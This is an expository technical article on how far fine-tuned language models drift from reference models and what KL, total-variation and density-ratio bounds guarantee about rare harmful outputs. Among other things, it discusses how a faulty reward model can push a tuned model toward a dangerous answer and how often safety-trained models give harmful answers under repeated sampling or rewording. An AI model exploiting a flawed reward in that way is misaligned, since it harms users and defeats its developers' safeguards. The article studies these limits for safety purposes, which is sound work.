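# How far a fine-tuned language model's outputs can drift from its base model and from human demonstrations, and what bounds on the drift are worth

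## What drift means and what it is measured from

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities, and drift is the size of that change, measured from a fixed earlier model called the reference model.

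People who worry about what a fine-tuned model might write would like to argue that if the reference model almost never writes something, such as working instructions for making a poison, then a tuned model that stays close to it almost never will either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes and then argues against a version of this, in which a penalty on drift keeps a very bad outcome very unlikely if it is unlikely under the original model.

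The argument has three premises:

1. The reference deserves trust where X is concerned.
2. X has a small probability under the reference, and somebody knows how small.
3. The chosen measure of distance controls the probability of X.

We test each of them below, in theory and against measurements of real models. For Cohen and colleagues, the source need be trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes in question, and it may be foolish or rude in every other way.

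### A distribution over whole texts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The sampler then draws one token and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities given to the drawn token at each step (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*).

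Suppose the prompt is "How do I open a stuck jar?" and the answer is "Run hot water", with each word as one token. If the reference gives "Run" a probability of 0.2, then "hot" 0.5 and "water" 0.9, the answer has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. If fine-tuning raises the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95, the product becomes 0.228, about 2.5 times as large. The three tokens contribute factors of 2, 1.2 and 1.06, which multiply, while the logarithms of those factors (0.693, 0.182 and 0.054) add up to about 0.93. Researchers work with logarithms because they can be added. It also matters whether a limit on drift applies to each token or to the whole answer, because a small allowance per token adds up to a large one over several hundred tokens.

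The probability of a long text is a product of many numbers below one, so it is tiny. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, whether or not it is harmful. The reference almost never writes any given long text, so a low probability for one exact text is uninformative. The argument has to be about an event, which is a set of outputs, such as all answers that contain a given harmful instruction. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of every text in the set. No one can compute that sum for a real model, so people sample outputs and count. A developer who draws 10,000 answers and finds none in the set can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the event has a probability below about 3 in 10,000.

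That figure also holds only for the prompts the developer tested. A model that almost never writes X when asked for a recipe may often write X when the prompt already contains its first half.

### The training stages and the penalty on drift

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The result is the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models from OpenAI. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained the base model, GPT-3, on demonstrations they wrote for about 13,000 prompts.

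In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a verification function. In mathematics, the function can compare an answer with an answer key, and *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the resulting reward as 1 or 0.

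A reward model is a rough copy of human judgement, and training against it tends to turn up answers that it overrates. The standard RLHF objective therefore subtracts a charge for drift:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over answers sampled from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for an answer and the reference's. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The ideal solution is a tilted distribution, which is the reference reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty is applied at each token and equals β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token. These penalties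 sum to the penalty for the whole answer because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

The penalty is an average over training prompts as well as answers, so it can be small even when the drift on an unusual prompt is large. In their formal work, Cohen and colleagues avoid this by taking the worst case over everything the environment might feed back to the model, a stricter condition than the usual training objective imposes.

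Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the model producing the kinds of text for which the reward model was still valid. In their story-continuation tasks, they also relied on it for coherence. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Engineers thus included the penalty to make training work. Safety arguments use it for a further purpose, and none of the original reasons for including it implies a guarantee about rare harmful outputs.

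*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the penalty a more principled interpretation, in which the reference is a prior belief and the reward is evidence that updates it. One commenter on the paper's forum version wrote that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack" and preferred that developers put what they care about, including diversity, into the reward itself. Another replied that if people never learn to give good feedback on hard matters, such as whether a complex answer is true, staying close to existing data is an important protection against bad feedback. They disagree about how much to trust the reference, which a theorem about distances cannot settle.

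### Demonstrators, base model and SFT model

Staying close to "the original" can mean staying close to any of three distributions: the demonstrators', the base model's, or the SFT model's. The demonstrators' distribution is the spread of answers that the people behind the training examples would give. Developers have only samples from it, so they can't look up the probability that a contractor would have written a given paragraph. They can, however, compute the probability of any text under the base model or the SFT model.

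The usual RLHF penalty measures drift from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used this reference, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the instruction-tuned model as the most common choice, with an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as an alternative. Such a penalty does not limit the distance from the base model. If SFT has already made an output ten times as likely, the penalty is measured from that higher probability. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR follows fine-tuning on preferences, so a limit measured from the start of RLVR would not count the earlier drift.

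Ziegler and colleagues measured drift from a pretrained model that they had first altered. For the story tasks they fine-tuned it on a corpus of books, and in all their experiments they lowered its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

Theorems about imitation measure drift from the demonstrators. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves, under some assumptions, an upper bound on KL(demonstrators ‖ imitator), most of whose terms shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Some guarantees on density ratios also measure drift from humans. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a human might take. According to a comment under the forum post *explained simply quantilizers*, one that picks from the top tenth is on average at most ten times as bad as the human.

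For the safety argument, it would often be best to measure drift from the human demonstrators, since they are the ones people have some reason to trust. But RLHF penalises distance from a model, and a fine-tuned model can stay close to a model of the demonstrators without staying close to the demonstrators themselves.

The SFT model can differ from its demonstrators by design. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models overfit after one pass through the data, judging by held-out loss, but they trained for 16 passes because longer training improved the reward-model score and human ratings. Held-out loss on demonstrations estimates KL(demonstrators ‖ model) up to a constant, so they accepted a worse match to the demonstrators on that measure in exchange for answers that people liked better. This was a sensible choice for a product, but it weakens any claim that the SFT model stands in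 for the demonstrators.

### The distances on one small example

Suppose a user writes "My ladder doesn't reach the gutter. What should I do?" and only four answers are possible, the last of which is dangerous.

| Answer | Reference | Tuned | Density ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a longer ladder | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.336 |
| Hire a roofer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −0.405 |
| Use a pole from the ground | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −1.153 |
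| Stand the ladder on a table | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 1.386 |

The **density ratio** of an answer is its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference. The largest ratio here is 4, for the dangerous answer.

The **KL divergence** from the tuned model to the reference, KL(tuned ‖ reference), weights each log ratio by the tuned model's probability and adds them up:

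0.70 × 0.336 + 0.20 × (−0.405) + 0.06 × (−1.153) + 0.04 × 1.386 ≈ 0.14 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Cohen and colleagues interpret the number as the evidence one should expect to gain, from an answer the tuned model wrote, that the tuned model rather than the reference wrote it. The opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ tuned), inverts each ratio and weights by the reference's probabilities. It comes to 0.16 nats.

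The **total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any one event. Here that event is "rent a longer ladder or stand it on a table", which has probability 0.51 under the reference model and 0.74 under the tuned model, so the distance is 0.23. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the table.

The two directions of KL are close in this case, but one can be infinite while the other is small. Suppose the reference never suggests the table, and the tuned model suggests it 4% of the time and scales the other three answers down to make room. KL(tuned ‖ reference) is then infinite, because the tuned model gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference. KL(reference ‖ tuned) is only 0.04 nats, because it averages over the reference's outputs, which never include the table. The RLHF penalty uses the first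 direction. Lambert shows that SFT minimises the second, with the training examples in place of the reference, so it penalises a model heavily for leaving out what the demonstrators write and very little for adding something they never would.

Total variation is lenient in another way. Suppose a faulty reward model scores the four answers 2, 1, 0 and 3, with the dangerous answer highest, and a developer permits any drift up to a total variation of 0.23. The distribution that maximizes reward within that limit moves 0.23 of probability from the two lowest-scoring answers to the dangerous one, which rises from 1% to 24%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, maximizing reward under a limit on total variation raises the probability of only the reward-optimal actions, however trustworthy the reference is. This new distribution is exactly as far from the reference in total variation as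 the tuned model in the table, but its KL divergence is 0.73 nats, about five times the tuned model's.

The RLHF objective penalizes drift but sets no limit on it. With the same scores, the average reward is 1.33 under the reference model and 1.72 under the tuned model in the table, a gain of 0.39. When β is 0.1, the drift penalty is only 0.014, so the objective favors the tuned model despite the dangerous answer. It would favor the reference model only if β rose above about 2.8.

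Ziegler and colleagues found early on that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training by at most 2% per step, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. This is closer to a budget, but the divergence can still overshoot the target.

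Developers have since moved away from this. According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training, they now tend to use a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes have no KL term. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no reference model. These newer methods limit drift from the version of the model that generated the current batch of training samples. That version changes as training proceeds, so many small permitted steps can add up to a large drift from the starting model. A model trained this way has no agreed limit on total drift to use in the safety argument, so anyone making that argument has to measure the drift afterwards.

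## Limits on how much more likely any output can become

The strongest limit on drift caps the density ratio of every output. Suppose that, for some prompt, no answer is more than C times as likely under the tuned model as under the reference. Then no event is more than C times as likely either. The proof takes two lines, in which Σ is a sum over every answer y in the event E:

P_tuned(E) = Σ P_tuned(y) ≤ Σ C × P_ref(y)

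= C × Σ P_ref(y) = C × P_ref(E)

If C is 4 and the reference gives harmful instructions once in a million answers, the tuned model gives them at most four times in a million. For common events, the bound is above 1 and so rules nothing out. In the ladder example, the largest ratio was 4 and the reference had a probability of 0.51 of suggesting either a longer ladder or the table, so the bound for that event is 2.04.

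No weaker condition gives every event the same bound, because a single answer is also an event. The proof also covers degrees of harm: if each answer has a harm score of zero or more, multiplying each term of the sums by that score shows that the tuned model's average score is at most C times the reference's.

C is hard to find for a trained model. Nobody can search all possible texts for the largest ratio, and sampling may miss it, because an answer whose probability has risen a millionfold can still be rare. The ratio can also be very large. If each of the 200 tokens in an answer becomes 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times as likely.

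If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution, which is the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. This cap is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 10⁴³ when β is 0.01. Real training may not reach the ideal solution, so the cap may not hold for the trained model. Methods that leave the reference model unchanged and select among its outputs give small values of C.

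### Serving one of n draws

Suppose a developer draws n answers from the reference model and serves one of them. The served answer can belong to the event E only if at least one of the n draws does. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances, which is n × P_ref(E), so C = n.

The cap of n holds for any selection rule, even if the selector is a faulty reward model or an adversary who wants the worst answer available. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each has the reference's distribution. With n = 64, an event with a reference probability of one in a million has a probability of at most 64 in a million after selection.

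If an adversary picks from n independent draws from the reference model, it can raise the probability of an event from p to exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to the union bound, np, when np is small. For p = 0.01 and n = 64, the union bound gives 0.64 and the exact figure is 0.47.

The argument requires the developer to serve a draw unchanged. If a second model merges the best parts of several drafts, or the developer prompts the reference model with its earlier drafts to get a better one, the served text no longer comes from the distribution the argument relies on.

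### Best-of-n in other measures of distance

Best-of-n takes n draws from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact distribution of the answer it returns. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores lower. If no two answers share a reward, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, which is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower.

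In the ladder question, the same faulty rewards rank the dangerous answer first and "rent a longer ladder" second. With n = 4, best-of-n returns "rent a longer ladder" 90.3% of the time. It raises the dangerous answer's probability from 1% to 3.9%, a ratio of 3.94, just under the cap of 4. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.49 nats.

Researchers usually compute that divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4. The derivation replaces each answer with its position in the reference's ranking, a number u between 0 and 1. If every answer has a negligible probability, the position of a single draw is uniform, and the highest of n positions has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n draws. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

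When answers have appreciable probabilities, each one covers a stretch of positions, so someone who sees the answer knows which stretch the draw fell in but not where in it. Losing information about a draw can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions (the data processing inequality), so the formula is an upper bound. Mroueh (2024) proved the bound this way in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, using exponentially distributed variables in place of positions. His proof allows ties in the reward under a mild condition. He also showed that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many answers and a continuous reward that differs for each of them.

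Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is within 2n(n − 1)δ of the true divergence. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats, so the formula is nearly exact for long free-form answers. For short answers, it can be far too high. If the reference answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward prefers yes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. For such cases, they proposed an estimate based on the reference's probability for the answer that best-of-n chose. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials suggest that the average of this estimate is also an upper bound on the true divergence, but they have not proved it.

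Several earlier papers treated the formula as an equality. This mistake is harmless in a safety argument because it overstates the drift, but it makes best-of-n look worse than it is when methods are compared by reward gained per nat of drift.

Mroueh extended the method to other measures of distance. The table evaluates his bounds, with the cap from the union bound alongside.

| n | Largest density ratio | KL(best-of-n ‖ reference), nats | KL(reference ‖ best-of-n), nats | Total variation |
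|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 0.99 |

KL divergence in the opposite direction is large because best-of-n almost never returns the low-ranked answers that the reference model often produces. Total variation is again a weak limit on rare harms. For n = 64, the bound would allow an event that almost never occurs under the reference model to occur in 92% of best-of-n answers.

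Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α. The divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1 and gives more weight to the largest ratios as α grows. For n = 64, the bound is 3.17 nats at α = 1 and 3.47 at α = 2. As α grows without limit, the bound approaches log 64, or 4.16, which is the logarithm of the ratio cap.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. It draws at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, ranked by its designers' utility function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

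Every action in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero, so C = 1/q. If actions can cause harm that the designers forgot to count, the quantilizer's average uncounted harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, provided no action's uncounted harm is negative.

Taylor proved that no strategy can do better than a quantilizer without more knowledge of the costs. Suppose a strategy makes some action C times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If the hidden cost falls entirely on that action, the strategy's average cost is C times as high. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest such ratio. A designer who accepts a largest ratio of 1/q gets the most utility from a quantilizer, which raises the best actions to that ratio until the probabilities add up to 1.

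Best-of-n improves on the reference less than a quantilizer with the same ratio cap, because only its very best answers come near the cap. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for n = 64. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same cap and beats a fresh draw about 99.2% of the time when there are many possible answers and no ties.

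On the ladder question, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 outputs the table answer 10% of the time and the longer-ladder answer 90% of the time. With q = 0.01, it always outputs the table answer. The guarantee holds in both cases, but with q = 0.01 it doesn't limit how often the table is suggested, because multiplying a 1% probability by 100 gives 100%.

### The reference probability

A ratio limit caps the fine-tuned model's probability of an event E at a multiple of P_ref(E), so calculating the cap requires knowing how small P_ref(E) is. If P_ref(E) = p, the chance that E never appears in N independent draws from the reference model is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Np). This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. If E never appears in N draws, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N.

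Suppose the developer uses best-of-64 and wants to show that, for one prompt, fewer than one served answer in a million is harmful. The reference model's probability of giving a harmful answer must then be below 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and showing this takes about 192 million draws from that model with no harmful answers.

The theorem also does not reduce the amount of testing. With 10,000 clean draws from the reference, the developer gets a limit of 64 × 3/10,000, or 1.9%. The same number of draws could instead have produced 156 served answers, and if all 156 were clean, the limit would be 3/156, also 1.9%. However, the result from testing the reference applies to any selection rule, so the developer can replace the reward model without repeating the test.

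Several groups have looked for ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by direct sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark from tiny models with one, two or four layers. Each estimation method had to estimate how often a particular token was a model's top prediction on random strings of tokens. They chose tokens for which this frequency was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with over four billion runs, and gave each method only 65,536 runs.

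Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare event, then reduces each hit's weight by the factor by which this raised its probability. A second approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Its better version splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so n real samples yield n² artificial ones. This did worse than importance sampling but better than a constant guess, which stood in for direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the activation approach because importance sampling only works if it finds inputs that trigger the event, and for some models no feasible search will find one.

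Wu and Hilton computed these scores after fitting a correction to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined the uncorrected estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often produced no hits and returned zero. The extrapolation method overestimated the probabilities, most severely for the rarest tokens.

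Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ could be reached through nine stages that each let through one sample in ten. The method's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more from token to token. Across the estimators, the scatter ranged from a factor of about 4 to a factor of more than 1,000 (about 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten). When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older extrapolation method scored better than theirs because it tends to overestimate. A safety argument needs an upper limit on P_ref(E), so the heavier penalty on underestimates seems appropriate here. But a method that usually overestimates doesn't guarantee an upper limit, and Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, which they have not tested at the scale of modern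 models.

Both of these studies concern a single token and random inputs, but the safety argument depends on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small safety-trained models, without trying to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, a judging model flagged the answers to 1.6% of the requests as harmful. It flagged at least one of the 10,000 sampled answers for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

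Some of the flags may be mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of requests. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, this method can't measure probabilities of real harm below the judge's error rate.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they had to sample. They drew from an altered version of the model that was more likely to comply, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 10 to 20 times fewer draws, the estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. There was no reliable figure to check estimates of much smaller probabilities against. The method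 can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model writes occasionally but the altered one hardly ever writes.

The probability of a harmful answer depended heavily on the request's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to the original wording and 0.28 to the worst rewording. With C = 64, the ratio bound is about one in 120,000 for the original wording, but for the worst rewording it exceeds 1 and so sets no limit.

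So the developer needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. They estimated how likely each prompt in an evaluation set was to produce the behaviour, then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to the highest probability they would expect in a much larger set of prompts. The forecast assumes that the evaluation prompts resemble those users will send, so the researchers suggest drawing them from past usage or small trials.

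Angell and colleagues tried this kind of forecast with their own estimates. They used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was easy because the random split put rewordings of the same 309 requests in both groups. A real deployment would bring new topics and people trying to find the worst prompt.

### Objections to relying on a ratio limit

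One objection is that the limit is only relative. A reference that gives a harmful answer 2% of the time may do so every time after selection with C = 64. A developer can choose a better reference, but will then have to measure the new one. Harmful omissions are a particular problem because omissions tend to be common. If the reference leaves a necessary warning out of one medical answer in ten, any C of 10 or more allows every selected answer to omit it, and a short, confident answer might well score higher without the warning.

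The limit also weakens over many decisions. If C = 64 and the reference gives a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁹, a developer who serves a million answers faces up to a 6.4% chance of at least one harmful answer. When decisions build on one another, the caps for each step multiply. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten unusual steps, and the reference takes each with probability 0.1. The reference would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh at every step could take all ten with certainty, if those steps scored highest on the utility function.

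One response is to quantilize over complete plans. The cap for the whole plan is then 10, and the plan's probability is at most one in a billion. But this weakens optimisation, since the best tenth of ordinary plans may contain nothing as good as a plan improved at every step. Developers also have reasons to prefer the step-by-step version. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best of several continuations block by block generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth as many candidates per choice. With four continuations for each of ten blocks, the ratio cap for the whole answer is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Near-access-freeness, a copyright guarantee that can use the same kind of ratio limit, also weakens over repeated queries.

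The third objection is that the cap applies to good outputs as much as to bad ones. This matters little for everyday quality, since best-of-64 can beat the reference in up to 98.5% of comparisons, but it matters a great deal for tasks the reference rarely solves. If the reference solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and the developer wants a solution half the time, C must be at least 500. Suppose the developer also wants no more than one harmful answer in a million. With C = 500, the cap guarantees this only if the reference's probability of harm is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, which makes harmful answers at least 500,000 times rarer than correct ones. Confirming that by direct sampling would take about 1.5 billion samples for a single prompt, with no harmful answers among them.

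## Limits on average divergence and what they allow for rare outputs

A developer can estimate the KL divergence by sampling the tuned model's answers, so a KL limit would be much easier to use in the safety argument than a ratio limit. But it guarantees far less about rare outputs. The exact solution of the RLHF objective obeys a ratio limit, but trained models are not exact solutions, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a model obeys one.

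### The exact solution of the RLHF objective

Take a single prompt and let r(y) be the reward of answer y. The tilted distribution is

P_tilted(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves with a few lines of algebra that no other distribution scores as well on the objective. Solving the definition for the reward gives r(y) = β log(P_tilted(y)/P_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any distribution Q over answers gives

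average reward under Q − β × KL(Q ‖ reference) = β log Z − β × KL(Q ‖ tilted)

Only the last term depends on Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the unique best choice. Dymetman notes that physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

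With the faulty rewards from the ladder question, the exact solution raises the probability of the dangerous answer from 1% to 1.2% when β is 10, 4.1% when β is 1, and 99.8% when β is 0.1.

The ratio cap from the previous section follows from the formula for an answer's density ratio, exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it can't be smaller than the value for the lowest reward. If the rewards span a range of width R, the ratio is therefore at most exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000, as given earlier, so an event with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most 2.2%. By the same reasoning, no answer becomes more than 22,000 times less likely.

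Rejection sampling from the reference also produces the exact solution. A sampler draws an answer y from the reference and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. The kept answers follow the tilted distribution, and finding one takes at most exp(R/β) draws on average.

The actual ratio is often much smaller than the cap. With RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0, the exact solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the reference is right with probability s, that factor can't exceed 1/s, because the correct answers can't have a total probability above 1. On a problem the reference solves one time in ten, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely, however small β is. The same limit applies to any harmful answer that the checker wrongly accepts.

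The cap no longer applies when the total reward has no fixed range. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, earning 1 for one and 0 for the other, until the task ends at a random time. The reference picks each action half the time. When β is 0.1, the exact solution almost always picks the rewarded action, so the density ratio nearly doubles with each step, reaching about a million after 20 steps. Learned reward models often have no fixed range either, and occasional very large errors in their scores cause further problems.

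### The exact solution as a Bayesian update

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the result to get a posterior probability. The tilted distribution has this form, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the correspondence exact by shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Each exp(r) is then between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the answer is acceptable. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the exact solution at β = 1 is the reference's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

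Values of β other than 1 change how much weight the evidence gets. Setting β to 0.1 divides the reward by 0.1, which raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all given the same verdict. A single reward model provides only one verdict, so a small β overstates the strength of its evidence.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and the search explores every text. They argue that the penalty prevents this by turning the task into approximating a Bayesian posterior, and that this explains why tuned models keep the reference's fluency and variety. They also distinguish between choosing a target distribution that doesn't capture what people want and failing to approximate the chosen target.

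Their most ambitious claim is that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They attribute RLHF's success to the KL divergence, because reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while some methods that minimise a KL divergence to a target work well without being reinforcement learning. They concede that their account doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in one group's RLHF runs, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

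Separating the failures is the useful part for the safety argument. A developer who discards every answer containing a curse word is conditioning on good evidence. If 2% of answers contain one, discarding them removes all the cursing and makes each remaining answer only 1.02 times as likely. Using a faulty reward is also a Bayesian update, but on unsound evidence. In the ladder question with β = 0.1, the resulting posterior gives almost all the probability to recommending the table.

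### What a KL budget guarantees

Now suppose we know only that a tuned model's KL divergence from the reference is at most K. Let p be the reference's probability of an event E, and q the tuned model's. To bound q, imagine a reward of log(1/p) for every answer in E and zero for every other answer, with β = 1. Then Z = (1 − p) + p × (1/p) = 2 − p, which is below 2. The identity above implies that no distribution scores more than log Z, so

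q × log(1/p) − K ≤ log 2

and therefore

q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

The bound holds however the developer trained the model, because the imaginary reward is only a step in the proof. The denominator is the event's surprisal, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. With K = 5, the bound on the event's probability is 5.69/13.8, or about 41%. A density-ratio cap of e⁵, or 148, would keep that probability below 0.015%.

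A model can reach the 41% by drawing from the reference's answers in E 41.1% of the time and from the reference's other answers the rest of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference is then 5 nats, although every answer in E has become about 411,000 times as likely. The table gives the exact worst cases, which for small budgets are well below the values from the simple formula.

| KL budget, nats | Worst case for a one-in-a-million event | Worst case for a one-in-a-billion event | One-in-a-million event under a ratio cap of e^K |
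|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

A model that answers only from E, in the reference's proportions, has a KL divergence of exactly log(1/p), which is the surprisal of E. A budget K at or above this value therefore places no limit on the probability of E. The simple formula becomes vacuous slightly earlier, when K is 0.69 nats below this value.

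A better reference helps little, because surprisal grows only with the logarithm of rarity. Making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference adds 6.9 nats to its surprisal, and at K = 5 its worst-case probability falls only from 41% to 27%. Lowering the budget K helps more, but K has to be tiny. It must be below about 0.0004 nats to keep a one-in-a-million event below one in 10,000, the same limit that a ratio cap of 100 would give.

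A limit on average divergence can allow large changes in rare answers because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a finite budget K can still allow an answer to become exp(K/q) times as likely, where q is its new probability. With K = 0.1 and an answer that the tuned model gives 1% of the time, that factor is about 22,000. The average stays small because the other 99% of answers barely need to change.

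Researchers often use a different bound, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) states for the average of any bounded quantity. For a single event, it limits the rise in probability to the square root of K/2. This is useful for common events, but it allows a rare event's probability to reach about 22% at K = 0.1 and sets no limit once K reaches 2.

### New outputs cost more than lost ones

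*TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for keeping outputs diverse, points out that an answer the tuned model stops writing contributes zero to KL(tuned ‖ reference). The divergence comes only from the remaining answers, whose probabilities must rise to fill the gap. If the reference refuses 5% of borderline requests and the tuned model never refuses but otherwise keeps the same proportions, the divergence is 0.05 nats. If the tuned model always answers "rent a longer ladder", which the reference does half the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats. KL(reference ‖ tuned) is infinite in both cases.

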